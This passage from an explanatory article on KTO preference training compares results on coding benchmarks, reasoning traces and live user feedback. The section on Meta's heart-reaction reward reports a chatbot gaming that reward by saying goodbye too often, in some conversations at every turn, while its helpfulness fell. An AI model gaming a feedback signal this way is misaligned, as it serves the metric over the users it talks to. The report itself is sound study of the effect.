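| Preference training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| DPO | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| KTO | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| KTO with function labels | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Nechnech and colleagues report relative gains over ordinary KTO of 11.3% and 9.5%. The absolute gains are 1.3 and 1.1 points, and on BigCodeBench Hard the difference is two of the 148 problems. The gains seem repeatable, since the new method beat KTO on both benchmarks with all three random seeds, by about 1.5 points on average. On the other five benchmarks, the averages differed by at most 0.2 points.

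Ordinary KTO performed about as well as DPO, although it could also use tasks for which the model had produced only passing or only failing programs. The extra information about individual functions helped more than the ability to train without pairs.

A repair experiment supports the function labels. Replacing the functions marked as faulty with reference versions made 74.9% of failing programs pass their tests, compared with 32.9% when the same number of functions was chosen at random. Labels from an AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, were much less useful. They matched the tests on 94.1% of faulty functions but only 52.2% of correct ones, and training on them reduced the BigCodeBench Hard score from 12.8% to about 9.5%.

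Results also depended on the class weights. Raising the weight of failing programs from 1 to 2.5 cut the LiveCodeBench score from 12.7% to 4.9%. KTO can tolerate unbalanced data, but this result suggests that weights set by a formula still need testing.

### Factual answers and reasoning steps

In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied KTO to models that reason before they answer. They ran Qwen3 8B on factual questions with and without reasoning. They labelled a reasoning trace desirable if the model was right only with reasoning, and undesirable if it was right only without. Each question therefore supplied a trace of only one kind, which suits KTO better than DPO. The dataset had 4,830 desirable and 2,143 undesirable traces.

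MR-Align adds information about the steps within each trace. AI annotators tagged each step with one or two of 15 strategies, such as breaking down the question, retrieving a fact or checking the answer. The tags describe what a step does, not whether it is true. Wang and colleagues then estimated how often one strategy follows another in desirable traces, in undesirable traces and overall. If a transition has a probability of 30% in desirable traces and 20% overall, its tokens get a weight of 1.5 in the implicit reward of a desirable trace. Upper and lower limits prevent extreme weights.

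The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions:

| Model | Questions | Before training | SFT | KTO | MR-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | NQ-Open | 34.1 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | SciQ | 67.1 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | NQ-Open | 29.9 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | SciQ | 68.4 | 65.8 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | NQ-Open | 2.9 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 12.8 |
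| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | SciQ | 13.6 | 36.1 | 28.5 | 39.6 |

MR-Align beat ordinary KTO in every row, usually by 1 to 5 points. Ordinary KTO improved Qwen3 8B slightly, made Qwen3 4B slightly worse and helped the DeepSeek model less than SFT did. Qwen3 8B had written the training traces, so KTO may have worked better on a model's own output. Nechnech and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a DeepSeek coding model with KTO. It scored 11.2% on LiveCodeBench after learning from a Qwen model's programs and 12.7% after learning from its own.

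Access to a search tool helped far more than any of these losses. It raised Qwen3 8B's score on NQ-Open to 62.8% without MR-Align and 64.2% with it.

Training with KTO can also be difficult. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, describes KTO as useful because paired data may be unavailable for less common language varieties. But the researchers found that its rewards and gradients were unstable, and they changed how the loss uses the reference point.

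### Feedback from live users

The standard argument for KTO is that it can learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but little published evidence comes from such data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends ratings from production traffic as training data for KTO. Jindal and colleagues, at LinkedIn, also cite users' ratings of answers as good or bad as a reason to use KTO, but they tested their version on two public datasets. An AI judge preferred their trained model's answers to the original model's 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on the other.

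Meta ran a large experiment with live feedback, using a reward model instead of KTO. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a chatbot's message. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

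In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the model trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Its helpfulness score, as measured by another reward model, fell by 16%. The trained model also learned to say goodbye too often, because users tend to add hearts at the end of a conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. A version with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

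KTO would not avoid these problems, because they come from the feedback. Han and colleagues counted every message without a heart as a negative example, although most users don't react. With about 999 such messages for each heart, KTO's recommended weighting would give each desirable answer about 1,000 to 1,500 times the weight of an undesirable one. Most of the "undesirable" answers would have nothing wrong with them. Explicit thumbs-down ratings would be better evidence of a bad answer, but they also come only from users who choose to respond.

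The reward model also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, since users rarely give a chatbot positive feedback for refusing. Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. A developer using KTO on user ratings alone would have no such safety reward and would need to add safety examples or another training stage.

### Preference losses and online reinforcement learning

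In 2026, developers often use these losses before online reinforcement learning, where tests and answer keys can supply the rewards. The pass or fail labels that suit KTO can therefore also guide online training. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance.

Offline losses remain attractive for smaller teams because the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. Nechnech and colleagues ran their experiments on two graphics processors with 24 GB of memory each. Meta trained a much larger model on 256 H100 processors, and each training run took one to two days.

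In Bathys, Chen and colleagues followed KTO with online reinforcement learning, using a method adapted to searches too long for the model's context window. The 27B model's score on the 200 BrowseComp questions rose 9 points, from 66.5% to 75.5%, whereas KTO had added 1.5 points to SFT. Completed searches rose from 73.5% to 94.0%, but accuracy on a Chinese version of the benchmark fell from 75.8% to 72.0%.

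Online training does not always succeed either. Two simpler reinforcement-learning methods did not beat the KTO model on any of the four benchmarks Chen and colleagues used. The shopping agent's developers tried reinforcement learning three times. In the best attempt, a score for partly correct recommendations rose from 0.02 to 0.42 during training, but the agent never found the exact product in those training runs.

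Chen and colleagues don't report results for a Bathys model that went directly from SFT to reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much of the final performance depended on KTO. They also don't show whether DPO would have prepared the model equally well.
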